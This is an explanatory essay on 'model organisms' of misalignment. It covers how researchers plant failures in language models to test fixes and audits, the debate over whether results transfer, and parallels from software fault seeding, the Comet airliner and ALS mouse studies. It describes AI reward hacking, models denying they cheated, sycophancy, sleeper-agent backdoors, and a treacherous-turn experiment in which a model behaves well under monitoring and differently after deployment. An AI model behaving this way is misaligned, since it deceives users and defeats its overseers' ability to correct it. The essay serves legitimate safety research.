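# Misaligned model organisms as test material for developing alignment techniques

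## What a misaligned model organism is

A misaligned model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained or prompted to show a specified failure, so that they can study it and try out remedies. The failure might be flattery, cheating on a test, or lying about one subject. Because the researchers introduced the failure themselves, they can check whether a remedy removes it or a detection method finds it. Most of this work uses language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

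### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input text into output text. In the process, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which vary with the input. The model's behaviour comes from training rather than being written by hand. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output scores better on some measure.

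The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns of language and fact. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample conversations in which an assistant answers the way they want.

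Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The developer therefore specifies a score and has to hope that the right behaviour earns it. OpenAI has written that the choice and weighting of these reward signals shape a model's final behaviour, and that each signal "has its quirks".

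### What misalignment means

Misalignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions may be those of the developer, the user or society. This tendency is separate from the abilities themselves. A model that gives a wrong total because it cannot add is merely weak at arithmetic, while a model that can add but gives the wrong total because the user seems to be hoping for it is misaligned.

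A model can become misaligned because the score used in training poorly measures what the developer wanted. It can also become misaligned when the score is sound, if it learns the wrong thing from its training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

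Three forms of misalignment come up constantly in research on model organisms.

**Reward hacking** is getting a high score in a way that the score's designer did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. The same models disavowed cheating when the evaluators asked them about it, so misunderstanding the task does not explain their behaviour.

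**Sycophancy** is flattering or agreeing with users even when that means telling them something false or harmful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates the best-known case to 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the developers had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, and the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere answers.

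**Deception** is systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to this. An openly available Qwen model responds to certain prompts with a claim that it ran code it had no means of running. A user who believes the claim has been misled. It is much harder to tell whether anything like a goal lies behind it, and the researchers use the more careful name "fabricated execution".

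### The borrowed term

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that scientists study closely because they expect the findings to hold for other species. They expect this partly because related species inherit many of the same genes and biochemical pathways from a common ancestor, as mice and humans did. Much medical research uses such animals where experiments on people would be impossible or wrong.

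The term "model organism" entered AI safety with a 2023 proposal by Evan Hubinger and colleagues and is now common. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines model organisms as models "deliberately trained to exhibit a particular misalignment failure mode". Some researchers produce the failure by prompting alone. The behaviour researchers want the organism to show is called the target behaviour, and the input feature that brings it out is called the trigger.

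Triggers can be narrow or broad, and He and colleagues built one organism of each kind. Their narrow-trigger organism answers multiple-choice questions normally unless the prompt hints at a wrong option, for instance by claiming that a senior researcher has confirmed answer E, in which case it picks that option. The broad-trigger organism needs no such hint. The team trained it only on computer code with security holes, and it gave harmful answers to a wide range of unrelated questions. For example, it suggested expired medications when a user mentioned being bored.

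Researchers also improve organisms as laboratory tools. Turner, Soligo and colleagues did this for the broadly misbehaving type in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Earlier versions needed a model with 32 billion parameters and gave coherent answers 67% of the time. The new ones reached 99% coherence, and the misbehavior appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Geneticists chose the fruit fly for similar reasons, since it is small, cheap to keep and quick to breed.

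The biological comparison is weaker when it comes to common ancestry. Two language models may share an architecture and much of their training data, which gives some reason to expect them to go wrong in similar ways. But a fault that researchers planted has no comparable link to one that developed unnoticed over months of training.

### Constructed and natural failures

A constructed failure is misbehaviour that researchers put into a model on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with such failures, covering 14 behaviours. One group of these models gives only positive feedback to users who work at the AI company Anthropic and treats other users normally.

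A natural failure arises in ordinary training without anyone intending it. The GPT-4o update is one example. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a stranger one. In one training process, the scoring model gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, developers fine-tuned newer models on the resulting answers, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

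The boundary between constructed and accidental failures is not perfectly sharp. Broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code was at first a surprise, and Turner and colleagues report a survey in which experts had found the result highly unexpected. Researchers now repeat the training to produce the effect, so the failure is constructed, although the training data contain no examples of the harmful advice the models later give.

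Constructed failures are especially useful for testing because researchers have a known answer to check against. They know the target behaviour and usually what triggers it, and they can compare the altered model with the original. With a natural failure, developers may not know there is anything to look for.

### Training fixes and auditing methods

Researchers test two kinds of technique on model organisms. Training fixes change the model to remove or prevent a failure. Researchers use auditing methods to determine whether a model has a failure, and which one, without removing it.

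He et al. set three criteria for a training fix: the target behaviour should drop immediately after the fix, it should not return with further training, and the model should keep its general abilities. The third criterion is needed because a fix can easily suppress bad answers by ruining all answers.

An auditing method succeeds if it diagnoses the model correctly. In AuditBench, a second AI model investigates the organism and then writes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any of the ten matches what the researchers planted. Other tests measure only whether a method can tell a misaligned model from a sound one. A method's sensitivity is the share of misaligned models that it flags. Sensitivity means little without the rate of false alarms, since a method that flags every model has perfect sensitivity.

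Kane and colleagues therefore trained five organisms, each with a control that matched it except for the hidden behaviour. They then tried ten common prompting attacks on every model. The attacks drew out the bad behaviour from organisms and controls at indistinguishable rates. An auditor who had tested only the organisms could have wrongly concluded that the attacks had detected the hidden behaviour.

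Techniques also differ in the access they need. With black-box access, an investigator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as any chatbot user can. White-box access adds the weights and activations. A black-box auditor might write the start of the model's reply and see how the model continues it. An auditor with white-box access could also look for patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable ideas, or alter the activations and see how the answers change. Developers have white-box access to their own models, but outsiders often do not, so a method that requires it is of limited use to an independent auditor.

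### One round of the loop

For example, suppose a team wants to study flattery and decides to build a model that flatters users about their poems.

1. **Build.** The team takes an ordinary model and writes 2,000 sample conversations. In most of them a user shares a poem and the assistant praises it lavishly, however bad it is. In the rest, users ask about other things and get honest answers, which keeps the flattery to one topic. The team fine-tunes the model on these conversations.
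2. **Confirm.** The team collects 100 bad poems that were not in the training data, and shows them to both the organism and the original model. The organism praises 90 of them, the original 15. On bad essays the two models behave alike. The target behaviour is there, and poetry is the trigger.
3. **Fix.** The team fine-tunes the organism on 500 conversations in which the assistant gives poets fair criticism.
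4. **Test on new prompts.** With another 100 bad poems, the organism now praises only 12. Then somebody tries song lyrics, and it praises 60 out of 100. The fix has taught the model to be honest about the sort of poem in the 500 conversations and has left much of the flattery alone.
5. **Revise.** The team adds lyrics, limericks and greeting-card verses to the corrective data and runs the fix again from the original organism. It then needs fresh test prompts, since it has used the old ones to design the new fix.

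The team develops an auditing method through the same loop, but with a different third step. It gives the organism to investigators who do not know about the poems, checks whether they find the flattery, and improves the method if they miss it.

The hint-following organism of He and colleagues is a real example of this. The team trained it on 2,000 questions, 80% of which included a hint at a wrong answer, and tested it on 200 new ones. Their main measure was the exploit rate, which is how often a model switches to the hinted wrong answer on questions it gets right without a hint. In a 20-billion-parameter model, training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning and correct answers then lowered it to 5.9%. Accuracy on questions without hints fell from 57.5% to 45.5% after the first training and recovered to 57.2% after the fine-tuning.

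The model already followed the hint about a quarter of the time before this training, so the organism exaggerates a weakness that was already there. A team that skipped the comparison would have attributed all of the 70.3% to its own training.

Another fix shows why one measure is not enough. In a smaller model, the team used a method that pushes the weights away from the cheating examples. The exploit rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but accuracy on hinted questions was 0.7%, so the model had almost stopped giving correct answers as well as planted ones.

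The team's revised method starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering. In the larger model, this cut the exploit rate to 2.0%, and accuracy on unhinted questions was 58.7%.

### From planted failures to unplanted ones

He and colleagues use a model with planted hints as a controlled stand-in for behaviour that ordinary training can produce; removing the hints was not their end goal. Most work with model organisms has a similar aim. The value of the approach therefore depends on transfer, meaning whether a technique that works on constructed failures also works on natural ones.

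Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their organisms got their behaviours from narrow, explicit fine-tuning, which alters a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals. A failure that emerged more diffusely could be harder to find, so an auditing method could do well on all 56 of their models and still miss it.

Some early evidence also suggests that methods tested on model organisms can transfer to behaviour that arose naturally. Kane and colleagues propose fine-tuning a small fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour and measuring how readily the model learns it. Models that already have the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily. This method distinguished the planted organisms from their controls where the prompting attacks had failed, and it then worked on the Qwen model's natural habit of claiming to have run code. With 5% of its parameters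 trainable, Qwen reached 64% of the full fine-tuning score for fabricated execution, but 0% for two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

That is an encouraging result on a failure that nobody planted, but other researchers had already found the prompts that bring it out. Kane and colleagues knew which behaviour to test for, which the auditor of a new model would have to guess.

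## The argument that alignment techniques need failures to be developed against

The main argument for building misaligned models, despite the doubts about transfer, is that researchers need failures to learn from. Engineers usually learn by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. If the worst AI failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, researchers can't learn from them this way unless they produce the failures themselves.

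The argument has five premises:

1. Engineers make techniques reliable largely by seeing them fail and correcting them.
2. The most dangerous AI failures do not supply cases to learn from, because they are rare, hidden or not yet possible.
3. Nobody can measure whether a technique works against a failure without trying it on a model that definitely has the failure.
4. Researchers can build models that have these failures, and they have no other source of definite cases.
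5. Techniques that work on the built failures will also work, to a useful degree, on natural ones.

If all five are true, researchers need misaligned models in order to develop alignment techniques.

### Learning from failure

Few people dispute premise 1. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues against relying on trial and error for AI alignment, but grants that it works well in most technical fields.

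The moon landing is an apparent exception. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Joe Carlsmith, 2024) gives it as a case of people getting something complicated right the first time. They first worked in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real one to teach them what they needed. Engineers therefore don't need a failed moon landing to learn from if their rehearsals are good enough.

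Premise 2 combines three problems. A failure may be too rare to study, or it may happen often without anyone recognising it. Other failures require abilities that today's models lack, so they cannot occur in those models.

The premise that developers lack real failures to study is less true of some failures than it was a few years ago. METR has caught models exploiting bugs in scoring code, and the flattery in GPT-4o reached the public, so developers can study both directly. The premise still applies to successful deception, because a model that deceives its testers well enough gets the same test results as an honest one.

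### What well-behaved models cannot show

Premise 3 is a point about statistics. Suppose a company has two programs meant to detect hidden deception, and it tests them on 100 models that it believes are sound. Program A flags two of the models. Program B prints "no problem found" whatever model it examines, so it flags none and looks better than A. Testing both programs on another thousand sound models would not reveal that B cannot detect deception.

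A program's sensitivity is the share of misaligned models it flags, so a company can't measure it by testing the program only on aligned models. If the company adds 20 misaligned model organisms to the test, it can calculate sensitivity as the number of organisms flagged divided by 20.

| | Flags among 100 sound models | Flags among 20 organisms | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
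| Program A | 2 | 16 | 2% | 80% |
| Program B | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The first column of results could never have exposed program B, and the second does so at once.

Running the programs on models in unknown condition does not get round the problem. Let *p* be the share of models that are misaligned, *s* the program's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of models that the program flags is then

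*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose *f* is 2% and the program flags 5% of the models. It could be that 10% of the models are misaligned and the program catches 32% of them, or that 4% are misaligned and it catches 77%. The company cannot work out *s* unless it learns *p* from somewhere else.

Even the false-alarm rate is uncertain. If a failure is well hidden, some models the company believes are sound may have it, so some apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

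A training fix has the same problem. If a model gives no deceptive answers to 200 questions before the fix, it will probably give none afterwards, whether or not the fix works. The company can measure the fix's drawbacks, such as lost accuracy, but not its benefits.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Some people conclude from this that nobody can validate an alignment technique without model organisms. Others draw the weaker conclusion that model organisms speed up development.

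The strong claim is false as a general rule. Premise 3 requires a definite failure, whatever its cause. A developer can test a fix for flattery on a model that became flattering by accident. Natural failures already caught are one of several sources of test cases besides model organisms.

The strong claim is much more plausible for failures that nobody has ever caught, such as a model that successfully conceals a long-term goal. Even for these failures, organisms only partly supply the missing number. The 80% in the table is program A's sensitivity to those 20 organisms, and its sensitivity to natural deception could be higher or lower. The strong claim therefore also depends on premise 5.

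The weak claim requires less. A team choosing between five detectors only needs to know which are worth more work, and organisms can be a quick way to compare them. But the comparison still has to transfer to natural failures to some extent. If the detector that does best on organisms does worst on natural failures, the team will quickly improve the wrong detector.

### The 2023 proposal

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and Perez (2023) turned the argument into a research programme. They were mainly worried about two failures. In one, a model does well in training so that its developers will deploy it, then pursues a different goal. In the other, a model behaves well under careful monitoring but cheats for reward elsewhere.

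They wrote that nobody at the time had strong evidence of either. Researchers were choosing projects based on philosophical arguments, and a model that was good at deception would pass the available tests. They saw interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, as the only real alternative, but thought it was several years from being ready. They also expected model organisms to help develop interpretability tools.

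One proposal is to start with models known to be deceptive, either because researchers designed them to be or because the experiment includes a way to check. One such check is a hidden scratchpad, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can read the reasoning, but they remove it before scoring the answer, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent.

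One of the proposed experiments tests for a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues another goal after deployment:

- The researchers give the model a prompt that instructs it to tell users that the AI hates them.
- They label every training conversation as training, and explain in the prompt that later conversations will have a deployment label.
- They train the model to give answers that score well for being helpful, honest and harmless.
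- They switch to the deployment label and see what the model does.

If the model now tells users that the AI hates them, it has held on to the instruction through training that rewarded the opposite.

The researchers gave this organism both its goal and its cue. Hubinger and colleagues call this "spoonfeeding" and want later versions to have less of it. The team could train the model to act as though the prompt were present and then leave the prompt out. It could also drop the labels, so that the model has to infer whether it is in training. Real people's health records in the input would be one clue that it is not, because developers are unlikely to train on them.

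The proposal arranges such demonstrations on a scale from least to most realistic:

1. The model can produce the failure when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
2. The failure appears in a training set-up that makes it especially likely, for example one with a cheat that is easy to find.
3. The failure appears in training much like the kind that developers normally use.
4. The failure appears even though the researchers designed the training to prevent it. For example, they penalise cheating, and the model learns to cheat only when it would not be caught.

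A result at the first level shows that a failure is possible, while a result at the fourth also gives some evidence of how likely it is to happen to a developer who is trying to avoid it.

Researchers choosing a level of the scale for testing techniques face a trade-off. At the first level, they know exactly what they planted, as premise 3 requires, but the failure may have little in common with a natural one. Failures nearer the fourth level are more like natural ones, but the model developed the behaviour without direct instruction, so researchers have to work out what it learned and why.

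Hubinger and colleagues say that testing should continue after a technique succeeds. If the technique catches or removes the deception, researchers should look for a harder model organism that defeats it. If it fails, they have a concrete case on which to improve it. They should also check whether the results hold as models get larger and developers spend more on training. Hubinger and colleagues report that a new demonstration can take as little as a day to make.

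They acknowledge that an organism's misbehaviour may come from a different mechanism than the natural version does, in which case a remedy might not carry over. This directly challenges premise 5. They respond by producing the same failure in many different ways and giving most weight to findings that hold across all of them. This would expose a remedy that depends on the peculiarities of one method, but not a weakness that all the artificial methods share.

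### If every organism can be trained straight

Hubinger and colleagues also say that if researchers build many models that make treacherous turns, and ordinary training on human ratings removes the behaviour from all of them, this would be evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely to arise in practice. They did not expect that result, and they mentioned preliminary evidence against it.

The inference is somewhat plausible, since training that reliably removes a tendency seems unlikely to let the same tendency grow. But the result is informative only if the organisms would have resisted training had the danger been real, and there is reason to doubt that they would have.

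Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* (2025) collects cases in which model organisms were easy to detect or to train out of their behaviour. Simple probes, which look for a pattern in a model's activations, can detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Some smaller sleeper agents lost the bad behaviour after further training that made no attempt to provoke it. Other researchers had trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, and training on weak examples was enough to restore strong performance.

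Real scheming might be just as easy to remove as the misbehaviour in these organisms, or the organisms might be "shallow", with misbehaviour that is only superficial. Redwood Research leaves the question open, and notes that the work on forgetting did not use models large enough for confident conclusions.

A possible solution is to make organisms deliberately harder to fix than the real problem. *Three types of model organism*, a post that sorts organisms by purpose, calls these "worst-case" organisms. If the planted failure is harder to remove than any natural one, a technique that removes it will also work on natural failures. Researchers would need a good reason to believe that it is harder, though, since the easy cases above show that a simple method can fix an organism that looks difficult. One commenter on the post objected that organisms can show that a failure mode exists but can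 never prove that one does not.

The 2023 proposal also argues that its programme helps either way. If misaligned organisms are easy to make, the world has a warning and plenty of test material, whereas difficulty in making them would mean that alignment is probably easier than people feared. The second inference could fail, as the proposal acknowledges elsewhere, because a sufficiently capable model might resist becoming a deceptive organism so that researchers would worry less. The proposal considers this difficult for a model to do and expects less skilful deceivers to come first.

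### Problems that nobody sees

Wentworth accepts premises 1 and 2 and builds his case on them. He argues that if people can see the problems with AI and iterate on them, humanity probably survives. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds in which iteration fails, and anyone who wants to reduce that risk should concentrate on those worlds.

Iterative design can break down because of deliberate deception or a sudden jump in AI abilities, but most of Wentworth's essay concerns more ordinary causes. In one example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings also hides problems, because it favours faults that people tend to overlook.

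Model organisms help with this kind of breakdown. Researchers who planted a fault know what to look for after the fix, so they have a chance of noticing if the fault is still present but no longer shows in the model's behavior.

They help much less with his next example. Someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works, and the owner shares the plans. The generator can easily be turned into a bomb, but the owner never thought to ask about that, and testing whether it produces power would not have raised the question.

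Here Wentworth's argument counts against premise 4. A team can only plant a failure that someone has thought of, so an unimagined failure will be missing from every collection of organisms, however large. Some failures that people could imagine would still be impractical to test. His historical example is leaded petrol, whose harm to people became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale.

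He also argues that trial and error works badly when people cannot measure what they want. It is easy to learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but much harder to learn how to help him decide whether he should, because a successful persuader and a good adviser may leave him equally satisfied. A model organism would not solve this problem, since the researchers would still need a way to score the advice.

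The essay predates the 2023 proposal and criticizes reliance on trial and error in general. A supporter of model organisms can accept most of it and reply that model organisms make trial and error workable for one important class of problems, those that are hidden but imaginable. The reply is sound for that class, but it gives up any claim that model organisms could validate a technique against every dangerous failure.

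### Is iteration certain to fail?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) works through Wentworth's reasons one by one. He imagines an AI roughly equal to a thousand very clever people working together. It already accepts correction fairly well in situations like those it was trained on, and a cautious team monitors it closely. Harms asks whether the team could iterate from there to an AI that accepts correction reliably.

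Harms thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail. He disputes only that failure is certain. He roughly guesses a 25% chance of disaster from sudden jumps in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the team should be aiming for. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms describes the exercise as thinking out loud, and the 11% depends heavily on the independence assumption.

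In the exchange that followed, Harms expected an AI that mostly accepts correction to search its own mind for bad intentions and report them. Wentworth replied that training can reward reports that sound like the result of such a search but can't directly control whether the AI actually searched, and faking the search might even be easier than doing it.

Harms compared the problem to testing whether a student understands algebra. The student might be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but each harder test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth was not persuaded. In his experience, people who measure an easy stand-in for something hard have usually misunderstood how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement.

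Model organisms partly answer Wentworth's objection. When researchers have planted a behaviour, they can compare the easy measurement with the truth and discard the measurement if the two do not match. Harms's team could not do this with the AI in his story. But a measurement that tracks planted deception might not track deception that arises naturally, so Wentworth could repeat his objection, and the dispute would return to premise 5.

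### The first critical try

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky approaches the same premise differently. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he did not claim alignment was impossible for a civilisation with 100 years and unlimited retries. His concern was that people would have to succeed on the "first critical try".

Carlsmith ties that phrase to the first moment when an AI, or a group of AIs, could disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on how the AI chooses to act, and they may not get to learn from a mistake. He thinks the world should try to ensure that no single AI ever has that much power, but finds it harder to see how to prevent many AIs from having it collectively.

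Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses space probes to illustrate the difficulty. NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates from Earth, so engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve how the battery discharged. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not send a fix.

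His other example is closer to the problem with model organisms. The Mars Observer went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. Testing the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced those eleven months. Likewise, a model organism reproduces some of the conditions that matter, but researchers may not know which ones it leaves out.

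Paul Christiano had already given the main reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the two. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, and he thought they could study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to deceive its developers.

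In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky does not defend that further idea. He says engineers did learn things from earlier missions that helped the Mars Observer, but not enough to get it to Mars. In the discussion beneath the essay, one commenter said the disagreement was about whether people can learn "enough", as opposed to "anything". Another said it depended on how much transfers from early systems to dangerous ones, and that this amount could not be determined from the essay or its analogies.

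That seems right, and it means the disagreement is about premise 5. Yudkowsky can accept that a detector improved on organisms is better than an untested one, while Christiano can accept that the improvement might be too small. Christiano also concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that they won't get clear evidence about which analogies are right. A company could have a detector that does well on all its organisms, with no outside sign that they were the wrong organisms to use.

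Carlsmith points out that rehearsals would be least reliable when AIs actively work against attempts to learn about their motives. Such AIs may behave differently because they are being tested, unlike a mechanical fault such as vapour in a fuel line. Hubinger and colleagues suggest running the same experiments on a series of increasingly capable models, including copies saved at different stages of one training run. If a technique starts to fail partway along the series, researchers will see this while the models are still too weak to do serious harm. If it works on every model in the series, they still have to extrapolate to the next one.

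## Constructed failures in engineering and medicine

Other fields have deliberately created failures for decades, and some have since compared them with real ones. Software engineers plant bugs, aircraft engineers break airframes in laboratories, and medical researchers give animals human diseases. Their results are relevant to premise 5, the claim that what works on constructed failures also works on natural ones.

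### Planting bugs to count bugs

Programmers check software with a test suite, a collection of tests that each run the code on some input and compare the result with the right answer. If every test passes, either the code is sound or the tests are too weak to expose its bugs. To find out how good the tests are, an engineer can use fault seeding, which means planting bugs in the code and counting how many the tests catch.

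The count also gives an estimate of how many real bugs are left. Suppose an engineer plants 50 bugs, and testing finds 40 of them along with 20 bugs that nobody planted. The tests caught 80% of the planted bugs. If they also caught 80% of the real ones, the code originally had

20 × 50/40 = 25

real bugs, so five remain.

The estimate depends on planted and real bugs being equally easy to find. If the tests had caught only 40% of the real bugs, those 20 would have come from a total of 50, and 30 would remain. If they had caught 95%, only about one would remain. Andrews (2005) found that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, in which case the engineer's estimate would be too high. Bugs generated by simple mechanical rules were more like the real ones.

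Mutation testing uses mechanical rules of this kind. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a plus sign in place of a minus. Engineers call each altered copy a mutant, and the share of mutants that the tests catch is the mutation score.

The university course notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, by returning *a* if *a* < *b* and *b* otherwise. One mutant replaces "<" with ">", so it returns the larger number. A test with the inputs 1 and 2 catches it. Another mutant always returns *b*. The same test catches it, but a test with the inputs 2 and 1 would miss it, because *b* is then the right answer. A third mutant replaces "<" with "≤". No test can catch it, because it behaves differently only when the numbers are equal, and then returning either one is correct.

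### Do the planted bugs resemble real ones?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants with real bugs in five open-source programs. They searched the programs' histories for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and found 1,179 candidates. They kept the 357 bugs that they could reproduce and separate from other changes.

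For each bug, they compared two versions of the developers' test suite that differed only by the one test that exposes the bug. If mutants are a good substitute for real bugs, the version that catches the bug should also catch more mutants. It did so for 73% of the bugs.

The researchers examined the other 95 bugs by hand. Better rules for making mutants could have covered 32 of them. In one case, a programmer had called a function that finds the first dot in a name when the code needed the last. For the remaining 63, the researchers found no obvious rule that would produce a similar bug.

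Some of the agreement arises because a new test often runs lines of code that no earlier test reached, so it is likely to catch more bugs of every kind. When the new test did reach new lines, the mutation score rose in 94% of comparisons. When it did not, the score rose in 59%, and the test caught only two more mutants on average. Still, the mutation score was better than the share of code run at predicting which suites would catch real bugs.

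These results support using mutants to compare test suites, which is the software version of the weak claim for model organisms. They give less support to treating a suite's score as the share of real bugs it would catch. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a suite would catch bugs like the 63.

Developers had noticed, fixed and written tests for all 357 bugs, so the 73% figure may not apply to bugs that nobody noticed.

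### The Comet's fatigue test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service in May 1952. At altitude, its cabin pressure was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, so the skin stretched on each flight and relaxed afterwards. Metal that easily bears a load once can crack after bearing it thousands of times, a process engineers call fatigue.

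In 1953 de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a 26-foot front section to test how many flights the cabin could withstand. The section survived about 16,000 cycles before its skin failed at the corner of a window. The company expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin looked ample.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a committee considered possible causes and ordered many modifications, but de Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin because they thought the fatigue test had removed any doubt about it. Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21.

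Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a complete Comet in a water tank. They repeatedly pressurised the cabin while bending the wings to imitate gusts. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more.

| Cabin | Loading | Pressure cycles before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Laboratory, after earlier tests at up to twice working pressure | about 16,000 |
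| Complete Comet in the tank | Service, then pressure and wing loads | 3,060 |
| Elba aircraft | Service | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft | Service | 900 |

De Havilland had used its section for strength tests before the fatigue test, and the inquiry explained how this could have lengthened the section's life. The metal at the window corners was under much more stress than the designers had realised, so at twice the working pressure it stretched permanently, by an amount too small to see. When the pressure returned to normal, the stretched metal carried less stress than before, which made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft it represented.

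The inquiry called this "at any rate a partial explanation" and said there could be no direct proof. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stress around them. Luck could also have contributed, since the inquiry's experts expected the strongest of many nominally identical structures to last at least nine times as long as the weakest, and the test section lasted only about five times as long as the cabin in the tank. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, states more confidently that the long life was largely due to the earlier overpressure.

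In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) tested a different Comet under pressure alone, without wing loads. Its first failure came after about twice as many cycles as in the earlier tank test, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. They concluded that the usual simplifications in fatigue tests are also likely to give a longer life than the structure would have in service.

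The tank test was simplified, so the investigators did not rely on it alone. They compared its result with wreckage from Elba, which showed signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window in the cabin roof. The break had begun in that area and was of the same basic type as the one in the tank. They recovered too little wreckage near Naples to be sure of the cause there. The FAA notes that from 1956 British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests.

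### Mice with a human disease

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, causing paralysis and eventually death. Mutations in a gene called SOD1 cause some inherited cases. Since 1994, researchers have studied the disease in mice that carry a mutated human copy of this gene. According to *Optimised and Rapid Pre-clinical Screening in the SOD1G93A Transgenic Mouse Model*, the mice lose the same kind of nerve cell as patients do and become increasingly paralysed.

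Many drugs appeared to help the mice and then failed in patients, possibly because they had never worked in the mice. Scott and colleagues (2008) retested eight published candidates under tighter controls, and none prolonged the lives of the mice. They concluded that most of the published benefits were probably noise.

Noise could produce a list of promising drugs. Suppose laboratories test 100 useless drugs, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. About five of the drugs will seem to work, and if the laboratories publish only those results, readers won't see the roughly 95 failures. *Mind the method!* (Franco, Fernandes and colleagues, 2015) describes the concern that false positives from small, badly designed mouse studies had led to trials in patients. ALS researchers issued guidelines for animal studies in 2007 and 2010.

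*Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* argues that chance and selective publication probably can't explain all the failures, and that the mice may be a good model of ALS caused by SOD1 but a poor one of other forms. A drug could then work in the mice but do nothing for most patients.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the mouse results were noise, researchers need larger and more careful experiments. The failures in patients are then no evidence against using the mice, because there was no real benefit in mice to carry over. If the mice have a different disease from most patients, better experiments on the same mice will not help. A team whose alignment technique works on model organisms and then fails on a natural case would also have to ask whether the original result was noise or the organisms have a different problem from the natural case.

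It can be hard even to establish whether an animal model resembles the human disease. Seok and colleagues (2013) compared changes in gene activity in people and mice after burns, injury and exposure to a bacterial toxin. For the genes whose activity changed in people, they found almost no correlation between the human and mouse changes, and concluded that mouse models mimic human inflammatory disease poorly. Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the models mimic it very well.

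The two teams selected different genes. Seok and colleagues started with genes that changed in people, whether or not they changed in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa looked only at genes that changed significantly in both.

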